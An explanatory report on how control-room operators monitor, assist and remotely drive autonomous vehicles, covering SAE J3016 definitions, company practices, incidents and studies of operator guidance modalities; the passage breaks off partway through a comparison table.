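# Remote operation of autonomous vehicles: how control-room operators and automated driving systems work together

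## What remote operation is and why driverless vehicles still need people

In remote operation, a person monitors, assists or drives a road vehicle from somewhere else, usually a desk in a control room. Companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks employ remote operators because the onboard software sometimes reaches a situation it cannot resolve alone.

Suppose construction equipment blocks a driverless car's lane. A road crew has sprayed temporary lane lines that lead over the shoulder, where cars may not normally drive. The car stops and sends a request to a control room, with camera images and other sensor data. An operator looks at the images, sees that the new lines apply to ordinary traffic and confirms that the car may follow them. The car then steers itself over the shoulder and past the machinery, so the operator has made one judgement and the software has done all the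 driving. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, describes much the same case in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

### The driving system and its limits

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014 and revised in 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is on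 it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

An ADS normally has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads and conditions its makers built it for. The domain may be limited by geography, weather, time of day or type of road. One example in the standard is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads.

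J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the software supports a human driver, who must keep watching the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4, the level of driverless taxis, the ADS performs the whole driving task within its domain. It also performs the "fallback", the response to a failure or to conditions outside the domain, so nobody has to step in. A Level 5 system does the same without the limits of a domain.

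A Level 4 fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull out of traffic or even return to its depot, but stopping in its own lane can also qualify. A car can therefore do everything Level 4 requires, without human help, and still end up stopped in the middle of a street with a passenger inside. It may then need a person to get it moving again. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that stranded vehicles take up the time of first responders, who have more urgent work.

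### Monitoring, assistance and driving

J3016 defines two kinds of remote operation. One is remote assistance, the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information or advice" to a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS performs the complete driving task throughout. In one of the standard's two examples, a vehicle meets unannounced road works, and a person supplies a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the ADS to proceed.

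In remote driving, a distant person handles the "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT" (the dynamic driving task) or of the fallback. The remote driver watches for hazards and may overrule the automated driving system (ADS) on steering and speed. In an example from SAE International, a campus delivery vehicle parks itself at the roadside after a failure, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard.

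Remote monitoring means watching one or more vehicles to notice when they need help. It has no separate entry in the standard, and it overlaps with the other two.

Remote monitoring can be told apart from remote assistance using J3016's distinction between monitoring and "receptivity". For example, a person who hears a telephone ring was not necessarily monitoring it. Someone who waits for requests is receptive, while someone who scans a wall of camera feeds for a stuck car is monitoring. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, places its own staff in the receptive group. According to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026), they do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles and respond only to specific requests from the ADS.

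Whether remote monitoring counts as driving depends on why the person is watching. In the vocabulary of the British standards body, BSI (2023), monitoring in order to make immediate safety-critical interventions is part of remote driving. A person who watches a shuttle with a hand on the emergency stop, ready to halt it before it hits a cyclist, would count as its remote driver even if they never press the button.

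The same obstacle can be handled by remote driving or remote assistance. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave an example in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the only way past it is to cross a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. A person in the operations centre can steer the car around it with cameras and a joystick, which is remote driving, or send instructions that the car carries out itself, which is remote assistance.

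Wendling added that the first car is Level 3 and the second Level 4. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) conclude instead that a Level 4 system that needs remote driving to recover drops to Level 1 or 2 for that stretch. The text of the standard supports a narrower test than either, which is whether the design depends on a human for the fallback. In SAE's example, the campus delivery vehicle remains Level 4 even though a person later drives it home, because it had already reached a minimal risk condition by itself.

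The definition of assistance does not fit SAE's own examples neatly. The ADS is supposed to perform the whole dynamic driving task, which includes recognising objects and planning manoeuvres, yet the assistants in the examples identify a bag and lay out a path. Bogdoll and colleagues write that, strictly, an assistant cannot classify an object for the ADS because classification is part of the ADS's task, but they still assign such systems to Levels 4 and 5. The bag example counts as assistance because the operator only tells the ADS to proceed, while the ADS keeps watching the road, sets the speed and brakes if something appears. This argument is weaker when operators specify movements more closely, and their input can range from a yes or no to a drawn path.

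The AVSC published a best practice in November 2023 to clear up this confusion for developers and fleet operators. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. The vehicle collects data, a "trigger" prompts a request, and the assistant responds. The document includes examples of triggers, data that an assistant might use and suggestions for training. It treats dispatching, monitoring and customer support as separate functions, even though one person may do several of them in a shift.

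The AVSC also treats remote assistance as not safety-critical. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that the vehicle "retains full responsibility for safe operation", so frequent requests would be a concern for a company's costs but not for safety. The one exception he named was a vehicle that should request help but instead keeps "driving confused without realizing it". The AVSC's rule assigns responsibility and is not a finding from road data, so it cannot establish that an operator's wrong answer does no harm.

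### Different names for the same work

Many engineers say "teleoperation", a word that SAE left out of its definitions because the literature used it inconsistently, and usage still varies. *Technical report of the working group “Research Needs in Teleoperation”* (2023), which Baumann, Bengler and colleagues wrote for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, uses the word for both remote assistance and remote driving. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field study with full-size vehicles, uses it for operators who take over control, and *When Stopping Fails* contrasts it with remote assistance.

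Companies also use their own terms. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues found "fleet response" at Waymo, "teleassist" at the truck developer Aurora and "mobility managers" at Nissan. Official terms also differ. European Union rules refer to a "remote intervention operator", who shall not drive the vehicle, according to the French transport ministry's directorate (DGITM, 2024). A drafting proposal for United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never intended to mean different things. Australia's National Transport Commission uses "remote ADS assistance" in *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS*.

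Because of these differences, two companies that each report fifty remote assistants may be describing different jobs. BSI's definition of remote assistance also includes giving information to passengers and other road users, which the AVSC would class as customer support. Some human-factors researchers use "remote assistance" only for helping people and call instructions to the vehicle "remote management".

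This report uses SAE's terms remote assistance and remote driving, adds remote monitoring as a third, and uses remote operation to cover all three. An operator is any person in the control room who monitors, assists or drives a vehicle, whatever their job title. An assistance request is a message from an ADS requesting information, approval or guidance on how to proceed.

In human-autonomy teaming, people and highly automated systems pursue a common goal through interdependent work and continuing coordination. Waymo's arrangement slightly resembles this, since its ADS can use or reject an operator's advice, but answering a question for the ADS is not enough to count as teaming.

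### Why unusual situations keep arising

An operational design domain lists conditions, but it cannot name every event that may happen under them. For example, it may include city streets in fair weather but not a crew painting new lane lines across the old ones. J3016 also notes that some conditions, such as the weather or the visibility of lane markings, change quickly during a trip.

Better software should reduce part of the problem. The ADS fails to recognise the empty bag, and improved perception may one day let it do so without remote help. The double-parked vehicle is harder because the ADS may perceive the scene perfectly and still have no way forward that the traffic rules allow. A human driver would look and cross the line, but a company may prefer that a person approve the exception before the ADS does the same. In the AVSC's road-works case, for example, the ADS has read the temporary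 markings correctly and requests confirmation only because shoulders are normally off limits.

Instructions from police officers and emergency crews are another difficulty because they override the signs and signals that an ADS otherwise follows. J3016 mentions an officer telling drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, and crews sending traffic off a freeway after a serious crash. When someone uses hand gestures, the ADS must also determine who is waving, what authority they have, and which car they are waving at. Local rules and road markings also vary, so a fleet that opens in a new city faces some of these problems again.

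Large fleets also encounter rare situations often. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 miles comes up once in several years for an ordinary motorist. For a fleet that covers four million miles a week, about what Waymo reported in February 2026, it comes up forty times a week. If engineers halve the rate of such situations while the fleet doubles its mileage, the control room receives as many requests as before. Without remote operators, someone would have to travel to each stuck vehicle, which takes time and money.

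### From early proposals to commercial fleets

Early plans for remote operation resembled a call centre. Nissan, working with NASA, proposed Seamless Autonomous Mobility, in which mobility managers would help cars past obstacles that the software could not interpret. The French supplier Valeo demonstrated a remote driving system in 2019. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), J3016 began as a vocabulary for the technology itself, and only later versions included human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance centres. When the definitions of remote assistance and remote driving appeared in 2021, Wendling's interviewer still called both functions "a bit over the horizon".

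Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to TechCrunch figures cited in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In February 2026, Waymo said it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time. By the autumn, its fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities, according to a press figure from InsideEVs cited in UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. Separate city-by-city estimates by Bloomberg, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), are reasonably consistent with this, with the ten largest local fleets totaling at least 3,600 vehicles.

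The firmest count comes from the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the commission's data that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Mileage is a better guide to the need for remote help than rides, because nearly half of the miles in the same data carry no passenger and an empty car can get stuck as easily as a full one. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports from the company's own safety data that Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million every quarter. These totals exclude Waymo's American rivals, among them Tesla, Zoox and Motional, and the robotaxi services in China.

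## How a vehicle asks for help and the request reaches a person

The most detailed public descriptions of assistance requests come from seven companies that answered questions from Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, in February and March 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the truck developer's answers, and Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro also sent letters. The companies were describing their own systems to a politician who had raised concerns about them, and none gave a figure for how often its vehicles request help.

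### Why a vehicle sends a request

An ADS identifies the objects around the vehicle, predicts how they will move and plans a path, and any of these stages can produce an uncertain result. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) lists two typical causes of a request, an object that the ADS cannot identify with confidence and the edge of its operational design domain. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern at a construction site, and the car may ask an operator which lane they close.

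Some requests are only precautions. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS contacts an operator in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". For instance, Waymo's cars treat a junction as a four-way stop when its traffic signals lose power, but Waymo (2025) reported that they occasionally also request a "confirmation check".

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure and then request remote assistance. Motional says its cars come to a controlled stop and that most exchanges take place while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's ADS keeps making decisions while it waits, and continues driving where it can. Aurora's trucks use freeways, where stopping in a lane would be dangerous, so the company requires that a missing answer not affect safety. A truck that gets no response to its request, which Aurora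 calls a trigger, would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

If the answer is slow, a stopped car may block the street until it comes, while a moving car may pass the place the request was about before anyone replies.

The request includes sensor data and sometimes a plan. Waymo's operators receive a question, live views from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS has detected, and they can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace. If traffic blocks a pick-up area, for example, the operator might suggest two lane changes to reach an outer lane. May Mobility's letter describes a similar arrangement, in which operators approve or suggest driving choices that may fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Checking a proposed plan for problems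 is less work for the operator than devising one.

### How software finds an operator

At Waymo, software matches each request with a free operator certified for that type of request. The operator usually deals with it in seconds, then returns to a general pool to wait for another vehicle. Operators who log out for a break leave the pool at once, and if a whole centre loses service, the software sends its work to another centre. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean. Collisions and dealings with the police go to a senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team.

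At Tesla, requests for help from the ADS or from riders enter a queue. Operators watch the queue, but internal software decides who connects to which vehicle. According to Tesla's letter, operators "do not connect to vehicles at will". A rider who requests help gets a two-way audio connection, so riders can reach the control room even when the ADS has detected no problem. However, Tesla mentions changes to the vehicle's path only in connection with requests from the ADS.

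Zoox's operators, whom it calls TeleGuidance tacticians, monitor the fleet, but the company says in its letter that they are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. They can then see what the ADS has detected and what it plans to do. Zoox does not explain what tacticians may do if they notice a problem before the vehicle reports one. The company also tracks how busy its tacticians are. If demand rises, it can bring in more staff, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders.

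Aurora, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility do not explain in their letters how a request reaches a particular operator. Nuro, which develops driving software for other companies' vehicles, writes only that its specialists provide "limited, structured input" when a vehicle meets an unusual situation. May Mobility mentions sessions that its operators "initiate" but does not say whether they can start one without a request.

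A pool or a queue works well as long as vehicles send their requests at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they also sent a burst of requests for confirmation. Waymo acknowledged that the requests formed a backlog and that slow responses in some cases added to congestion. Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars already had a rule for dark signals, so many of the requests were probably unnecessary.

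### What happens to the answer

When an answer arrives, the ADS compares it with what the sensors currently detect. Waymo's letter cites a video in which an operator suggests a route and the car waits to take it because a cyclist is about to enter the path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, then rejoins the road at the operator's suggestion. One incident can involve several rounds of advice, and the ADS may also reject a suggestion.

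Waymo claims that its ADS resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an operator replies, perhaps because the obstacle has moved or the car has come close enough to see past it. If this is true, the number of requests would greatly exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. But Waymo gives no percentage, and the remaining requests probably include the hardest ones, in which a car may stay where it is until someone responds. Requests that the ADS resolves itself may also have taken up an operator's attention.

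Companies and researchers differ on when an exchange ends. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a study of what remote operators need on their screens, the operator receives a notification, assesses the situation, confirms a path and monitors the vehicle as it follows the path before the connection ends. Waymo's operators, by contrast, return to the pool once the car proceeds.

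Shi and colleagues consider this safe enough while the vehicle stays within its operational design domain. They would require monitoring when an operator's answer sends the vehicle somewhere its own software would have avoided. For example, if the ADS detects an object in the road and an operator tells it the area is clear, it may ignore the object, and they argue that it can then no longer reliably avoid a collision. Waymo relies on the ADS to keep checking each suggestion against current conditions. That is a good safeguard if a cyclist appears after the operator has replied, but it would offer less protection if the operator had told the ADS to disregard an object it was about to hit.

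Operators cannot resolve some requests remotely. In those cases, a Motional car stays stopped, and the company may send field staff to it. Waymo has a roadside team that can retrieve a car manually.

Every company records these exchanges, but they record different things. Aurora links each session to the operator's user account and starts recording when the operator opens the assistance software, so the time the truck spent waiting before that would have to come from another log. May Mobility adds its operators' proposals to the vehicle's log and records their screens for the whole shift, but does not keep the raw data streamed to them. Tesla audits selected sessions each week.

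### When no request comes

A request for help depends on the ADS detecting that it has a problem. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and operators who wait for requests have no reason to look. Koopman made an exception for this case when he described remote assistance as not safety-critical.

Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 show what such a failure might look like. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents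 had caused no collisions or injuries.

In these reports, neither the department nor Waymo says whether the cars had requested help. They may have done so and received a wrong or late answer from an operator. An earlier recall is better evidence that a car can miss a problem altogether, and so not request help. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a further recall in November over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic.

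Flooded roads may involve a different kind of mistake. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles whose software could slow them down and then drive them into standing water on faster roads (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). The slowing suggests that the ADS had detected something but underestimated the danger. If so, it had at least some basis for requesting help.

Engineers could set the ADS to request help at a lower level of doubt. This would catch more mistakes of the second kind, but it would not help when the software is confident and wrong. It would also lead to more unnecessary requests and longer queues on days like the San Francisco power cut.

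Another solution is to let other people start the exchange. Tesla lets riders do this, and Waymo puts a QR code on its cars for emergency services. An incident in Austin, Texas, showed how long this can take. During the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a road while attempting a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs the event from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived after about 30 seconds and scanned the code to reach Waymo's staff. Getting into the car took him about another 30 seconds, and switching off the ADS and driving away took nearly a minute more. By then the ambulance had taken another route. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

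### Letting operators step in unasked

A company can also have operators watch vehicles and act on what they notice. Shi and colleagues call this "proactive" assistance, and they call assistance that follows a request "reactive." For example, an operator might notice a defect and deactivate the vehicle. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a more demanding job, in which an operator continuously supervises a vehicle and has a safety-critical duty to intervene.

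An operator could in principle have stopped the cars on the California freeway before they reached the workers, but only by looking at the right car at the right time and quickly recognising the closure. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost 90 metres in three seconds. An operator watching many vehicles may well miss that moment, and giving each vehicle its own operator would lose much of the saving from removing the driver.

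Operators who may step in at any time sometimes do so when they should not. A vehicle that slows for a good reason can look stuck to someone who cannot tell what its software is responding to. Bogg and Birrell (2026) found in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert reduced such unnecessary interventions. So a company that chooses proactive assistance still has to tell its operators what the ADS is doing, much as it would if the vehicle had asked for help.

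### What vehicles need help with

Motional is the only one of the seven companies to publish figures on what causes its remote interactions, and those figures cover just one cause. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved getting around unusual static obstacles. By March 2026, the share had fallen to about 6%. In its letter, Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and other improvements in avoiding obstacles.

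These figures are shares of the total, so they do not show how many requests disappeared. If there were 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles, a fall to 6% could mean that the other ten stayed the same while obstacle requests fell to less than one and the total to about eleven. It could also mean that the total stayed at 100 while requests about other things rose from ten to 94. Motional's figures fit either case, or anything in between. They do show that the mix of requests can change almost completely within four years, which matters for anyone who trains operators or designs their screens around today's typical problem.

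Researchers have tried to list in advance the situations in which a vehicle might need help. *A Helping Human Hand* (2022), from the German Aerospace Center, collected scenarios for driverless public transport, 74 of them by a later count. *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* is based on interviews with 14 specialists in the field. In *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) objected that control rooms and short trials cover only a narrow range of routes and conditions, so they turned to people who deal with ordinary traffic.

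A team from Coventry University studied the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, where a project is introducing a Level 4 shuttle. They interviewed 13 local experts, including bus drivers, marshals and event managers, in two group sessions of about an hour. The participants described difficult situations on sticky notes and placed them on a map of the shuttle's route. The researchers turned these into 105 scenarios with four sources of trouble: animals, objects, other road users and the venue's own traffic control. Examples include a stag jumping a fence, carpet rolls left on the road and a forklift on the wrong side.

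The team then classified each scenario by whether a vehicle would have difficulty perceiving what is there, manoeuvring around it or deciding where to go.

| What the vehicle would find difficult | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Perception only | 7 |
| Manoeuvre only | 4 |
| Decision only | 7 |
| Perception and manoeuvre | 42 |
| Perception and decision | 15 |
| Manoeuvre and decision | 2 |
| All three | 28 |

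Perception is part of the problem in 92 of the 105 scenarios, and only two scenarios combine manoeuvre and decision problems without a perception problem. A service that relies on requests from the vehicle can miss perception problems, because a vehicle that fails to perceive the carpet rolls, for example, will not request help with them.

The scenarios about the venue's traffic control involve changes that staff in its control centre know about before any shuttle meets them. They open and close routes, reverse the direction of traffic and sometimes send cars through the car parks to make a longer queue. They may also suspend all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at the nearby airport. The control centre has no direct link to the vehicles. A call from the venue to the shuttle's control room would be more useful than a request from a shuttle that has already reached the closed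 road.

The catalogue does not record how often these scenarios occur. It lists a stag and a stray delivery box once each, however common they are. The experts had also just heard a presentation on the risks of automated vehicles, which may have influenced what they mentioned. Medojevic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether more interviews would have produced new scenarios, and that an event venue may differ from other places.

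### Turning answers into training data

Logged exchanges can also help engineers improve the ADS. Motional writes that path plans reviewed by its operators, together with vehicle data, "can become high-confidence training data". Each record pairs a scene that was difficult for the software with a path that a person approved or suggested. Engineers can use these pairs to train the software to produce similar paths in similar scenes. If that works, one answer from Motional's operators in Las Vegas could save every vehicle in the fleet from having to ask the same question. Aurora also reviews recorded sessions to improve its product, but does not say whether it trains the ADS on them.

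Motional does not claim that operators' answers caused the drop in its requests about obstacles, and it has published no test that separates their effect from that of other engineering work. An operator who approves a poor path also creates a poor example, unless a reviewer catches it or engineers check how the manoeuvre turned out.

Companies can also use the same records to train people. May Mobility turns exchanges that its operators could have handled better into practice simulations, and Waymo's trainees work through recordings of real events.

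However, the records come from situations in which a vehicle requested help, so as training data for the ADS they contain few examples of situations the vehicle misjudged with confidence. Engineers have to find those in other ways, often after something has gone wrong, as with the flooded road in San Antonio that led to Waymo's recall.

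## The forms an operator's guidance can take

An operator may reply to an assistance request with one word, draw a line on a map or turn a steering wheel. The form in which the input reaches the vehicle is called the interaction modality. The table lists eight modalities, roughly in order of how much of the driving decision the operator makes.

| Modality | What the operator enters | What the ADS still does |
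|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | Yes, no or a label | Decides whether and how to proceed |
| Approving a manoeuvre | Consent or refusal | Plans the manoeuvre, times it and carries it out |
| Choosing among paths | A selection from several options | Generates the options, then drives the chosen one |
| Correcting perception | A change to the ADS's model of its surroundings | Plans a new path from the changed model |
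| Placing waypoints or drawing a trajectory | Points or a line on the road | Follows the route, and with waypoints also checks and refines it |
| Issuing commands | The name of a manoeuvre | Works out the details, to an extent that varies by command |
| Moving the vehicle at walking pace | A prompt to move, or brief direct control | Limits the speed; the rest depends on the design |
| Remote driving | Continuous steering, acceleration and braking | Little or nothing, or overrides dangerous inputs |

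The following example shows how much the form of guidance matters. On a two-lane street, traffic cones close a driverless car's lane for 30 metres. To get past, the car must cross a solid centre line, use the oncoming lane for a few seconds and return to its own side. It has stopped in front of the cones and sent a request for guidance.

### Answers and approvals

In one form of guidance, the operator only answers factual questions from the ADS, which keeps every driving decision. For example, the ADS might ask whether cones close the whole lane, and the operator looks at the camera images and answers yes. The answer gets the car moving only if the missing fact was the whole problem. If the ADS's rules forbid it to cross a solid line, it still has no permitted way around the closed lane.

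The faster a fact can change, the sooner the operator's answer must reach the car. Traffic cones will probably still be there in ten seconds, so a slow reply about them only delays the car. A reply that the oncoming lane is clear could be wrong before it arrives. Fixed questions can also keep the operator from passing on important information. An operator who can enter only yes or no can't report that a worker is waving cars through.

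In an approval, the ADS has already planned the manoeuvre and needs the operator's consent to carry it out. The car sends its plan to cross the line, pass the cones and return, and the operator decides whether the plan is acceptable. The ADS still waits for a gap in the traffic, steers and sets the speed. At May Mobility and Motional, as at Waymo, the ADS checks the operator's answer against current conditions before acting on it.

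Approval works fairly well despite delay because the operator decides whether the car may cross the line, and the software decides when. However, an operator who has approved many good plans in a row may only glance at the next one. If the operator refuses the plan and cannot suggest another, the car stays where it is.

### Choosing among paths

The ADS can also generate several paths and let the operator pick one. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) calls this path planning, while *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) calls it collaborative planning. For the second paper, eight specialists rated six ways of guiding a vehicle remotely.

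At the cones, the car might offer one path close beside them, another further into the oncoming lane and a third that backs away. An operator who notices a worker at the edge of the closed area could choose the second path. The ADS then drives that path and can still wait or stop, as it can after an approval.

Selecting a path takes a single input, so it does not depend on a steady connection. However, the operator cannot choose a path that the software has not generated. If the ADS treats the solid line as impassable, every option may stop short of it. Colley and colleagues point out that path planning is the simplest of their modalities for the operator but requires the most capable vehicle.

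### Correcting what the vehicle perceives

An ADS plans its path from an internal model of the objects and free space around it. In perception modification, the operator edits that model and the ADS replans its path. Researchers developed the idea for vehicles that stop for an object that does not exist or can safely be ignored. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, include it in a tablet interface for operators. The operator selects an object and labels it as free space, a static object or a dynamic object. In another example, the operator tells the ADS that it may drive on the pavement.

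To get the vehicle past the cones, the operator could mark part of the oncoming lane as drivable and let the ADS find its own way around. Deleting the cones as objects would be a bad solution because they are real and may be protecting workers behind them. Brecht and colleagues describe edits to the drivable space and the map as possible extensions of the original concept.

With perception modification, the operator enters very little, but a mistake can do more harm than a badly chosen path. An ADS can refuse a bad path, but Shi and colleagues warned that it may hit an object the operator has told it to ignore. Brecht's specialists expected operator errors to create more risk with perception modification than with waypoints or a choice of paths, but less than with any form of remote driving.

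They also ranked correcting the model last of the six for controllability, meaning how well an operator can judge the situation and then choose and carry out a response. Correcting the model does not tell the car where to go, so the operator cannot be sure which path it will take. Delay matters little when the correction concerns a phantom object, but a correction that marks a lane as free is valid only until something enters the lane.

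### Waypoints and drawn trajectories

With waypoint guidance, the operator places points on the road for the vehicle to follow. At the cones, the operator might place one point to the left of the first cone, two more alongside the closed area and a last one back in the original lane. The ADS checks the route and turns it into a path the car can drive. With trajectory guidance, the operator defines the whole path and the vehicle follows it.

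Both methods are useful when the ADS cannot find an acceptable path itself, for instance because it cannot identify which lane the cones mark. They are also less affected by delay than direct steering, because the vehicle follows the path on its own between inputs. In an earlier simulation that Brecht and colleagues reviewed, trajectory guidance worked better than direct steering under latency and on slippery roads, but drivers took longer to finish the course.

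Time is the main weakness of both. The car may reach the end of one short route before the operator has added the next, which produces stop-and-go driving. Traffic also keeps moving while the operator draws. One participant in Tener and Lanir's study objected that she had to "create something static in a dynamic world". If a van appears in the oncoming lane after the operator has finished drawing, the car needs its own collision avoidance or an operator who is still watching.

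Researchers disagree about whether drawing a trajectory counts as driving. Brecht and colleagues class it as remote driving and setting waypoints as remote assistance. Colley and colleagues class both as assistance because, in their version, the ADS controlled the speed and avoided collisions in both cases. They describe a trajectory as many waypoints joined together. Drawing a trajectory can therefore fall into either category, depending on what the software does with it.

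### Commands

With a command, the operator chooses a manoeuvre and the ADS works out the details. Tener and Lanir, at the University of Haifa, built their interface around commands such as "Bypass from Left", "Reroute" and "Progress Slowly". When the ADS recognises what has stopped it, software offers the operator suitable commands. At the cones, the operator would tap "Bypass from Left", and the ADS would plan a path over the line and wait for a gap.

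The menu depends on the ADS's diagnosis, so a second tab lists every command in case the ADS diagnoses the problem incorrectly. The same desk also has a steering wheel and pedals. The commands are the same for a car, a shuttle or a truck, so operators who use them instead of the wheel do not have to get used to how each vehicle handles.

The researchers made the prototype's 175 screens from simulations of a police roadblock, a junction with heavy traffic and a static obstacle. Fourteen people tried the prototype in video calls averaging 90 minutes. Twelve had operated unmanned ground vehicles, many of them during army service, and two had helped develop teleoperation systems.

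Thirteen of the fourteen participants considered commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. Four of those thirteen added that it depended on the situation, and one estimated that commands would handle seven cases in ten, with manual driving for the rest. The participants were experienced, but they were giving opinions of an idea after clicking through prepared screens, so the study could not measure how quickly or safely they would have guided a moving vehicle.

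Five participants wanted changes to the "Progress Slowly" command, and one asked whether the vehicle would move a fixed distance and then stop. Another participant distinguished commands that hand over a whole task, such as "Bypass from Left", from those that take effect at once. An operator at a busy junction might press "Progress Slowly" repeatedly, which is close to driving the vehicle with buttons.

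Commands have no fixed place in the order of guidance forms because they differ in how much they leave the ADS to decide and how much delay they tolerate. "Bypass from Left" leaves the ADS more to decide than a drawn trajectory does, and it can arrive a few seconds late without much harm. "Progress Slowly" tolerates less delay if the operator is timing each press to a gap in the traffic.

Commands can also fail because they do not solve the problem. Four participants were reluctant to use "U-turn" at the busy junction because turning around would not get the vehicle into the traffic or let it continue on its planned route.

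### Remote driving

Under direct control, the operator sends continuous steering and speed signals, usually with a wheel and pedals. To pass the cones, the operator would pull out across the line, watch for oncoming traffic through the cameras and steer back in. The ADS does not need to interpret the cones or the line, so this can work when both its perception and its planning have failed. The operator can also change course halfway through, for example if a worker signals the car to stop.

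Direct control tolerates the least delay of any form of guidance, because each steering correction depends on a recent video image and must reach the car quickly. The operator also cannot feel the car accelerate or the road slope, and may not hear the street.

Shared control adds software that checks the operator's inputs and replaces any that would cause a collision. Studies that Brecht and colleagues reviewed found fewer collisions with shared control than with direct control. It still relies on a good connection, and operators may find it hard to understand why the car has not followed their inputs. If the car stopped because the ADS detected a phantom object, the shared-control software may also brake when the operator tries to drive through it. Brecht and colleagues therefore argue that operators need a way to overrule the vehicle's perception while driving.

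### Which modality works best

Colley and colleagues used a driving simulation to compare three forms of guidance: choosing among paths, placing waypoints and drawing trajectories. Their 23 participants, aged 18 to 28, had no experience of remote control. They guided automated vehicles through road works on a three-lane road, using a mouse, a keyboard and one monitor. Each participant used every form of guidance with one, two, three and four simultaneous requests, for a total of 12 trials and 30 requests per person. They had 120 seconds per trial to resolve all the requests, and each vehicle had to cover 600 metres. The vehicles controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but did not check whether a path led out of the road works.

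Participants resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance, and the gap between it and the other forms of guidance grew sharply when four requests arrived at once. Vehicles also waited the longest for attention with trajectory guidance and the shortest with path planning.

| Measure | Choosing paths | Waypoints | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
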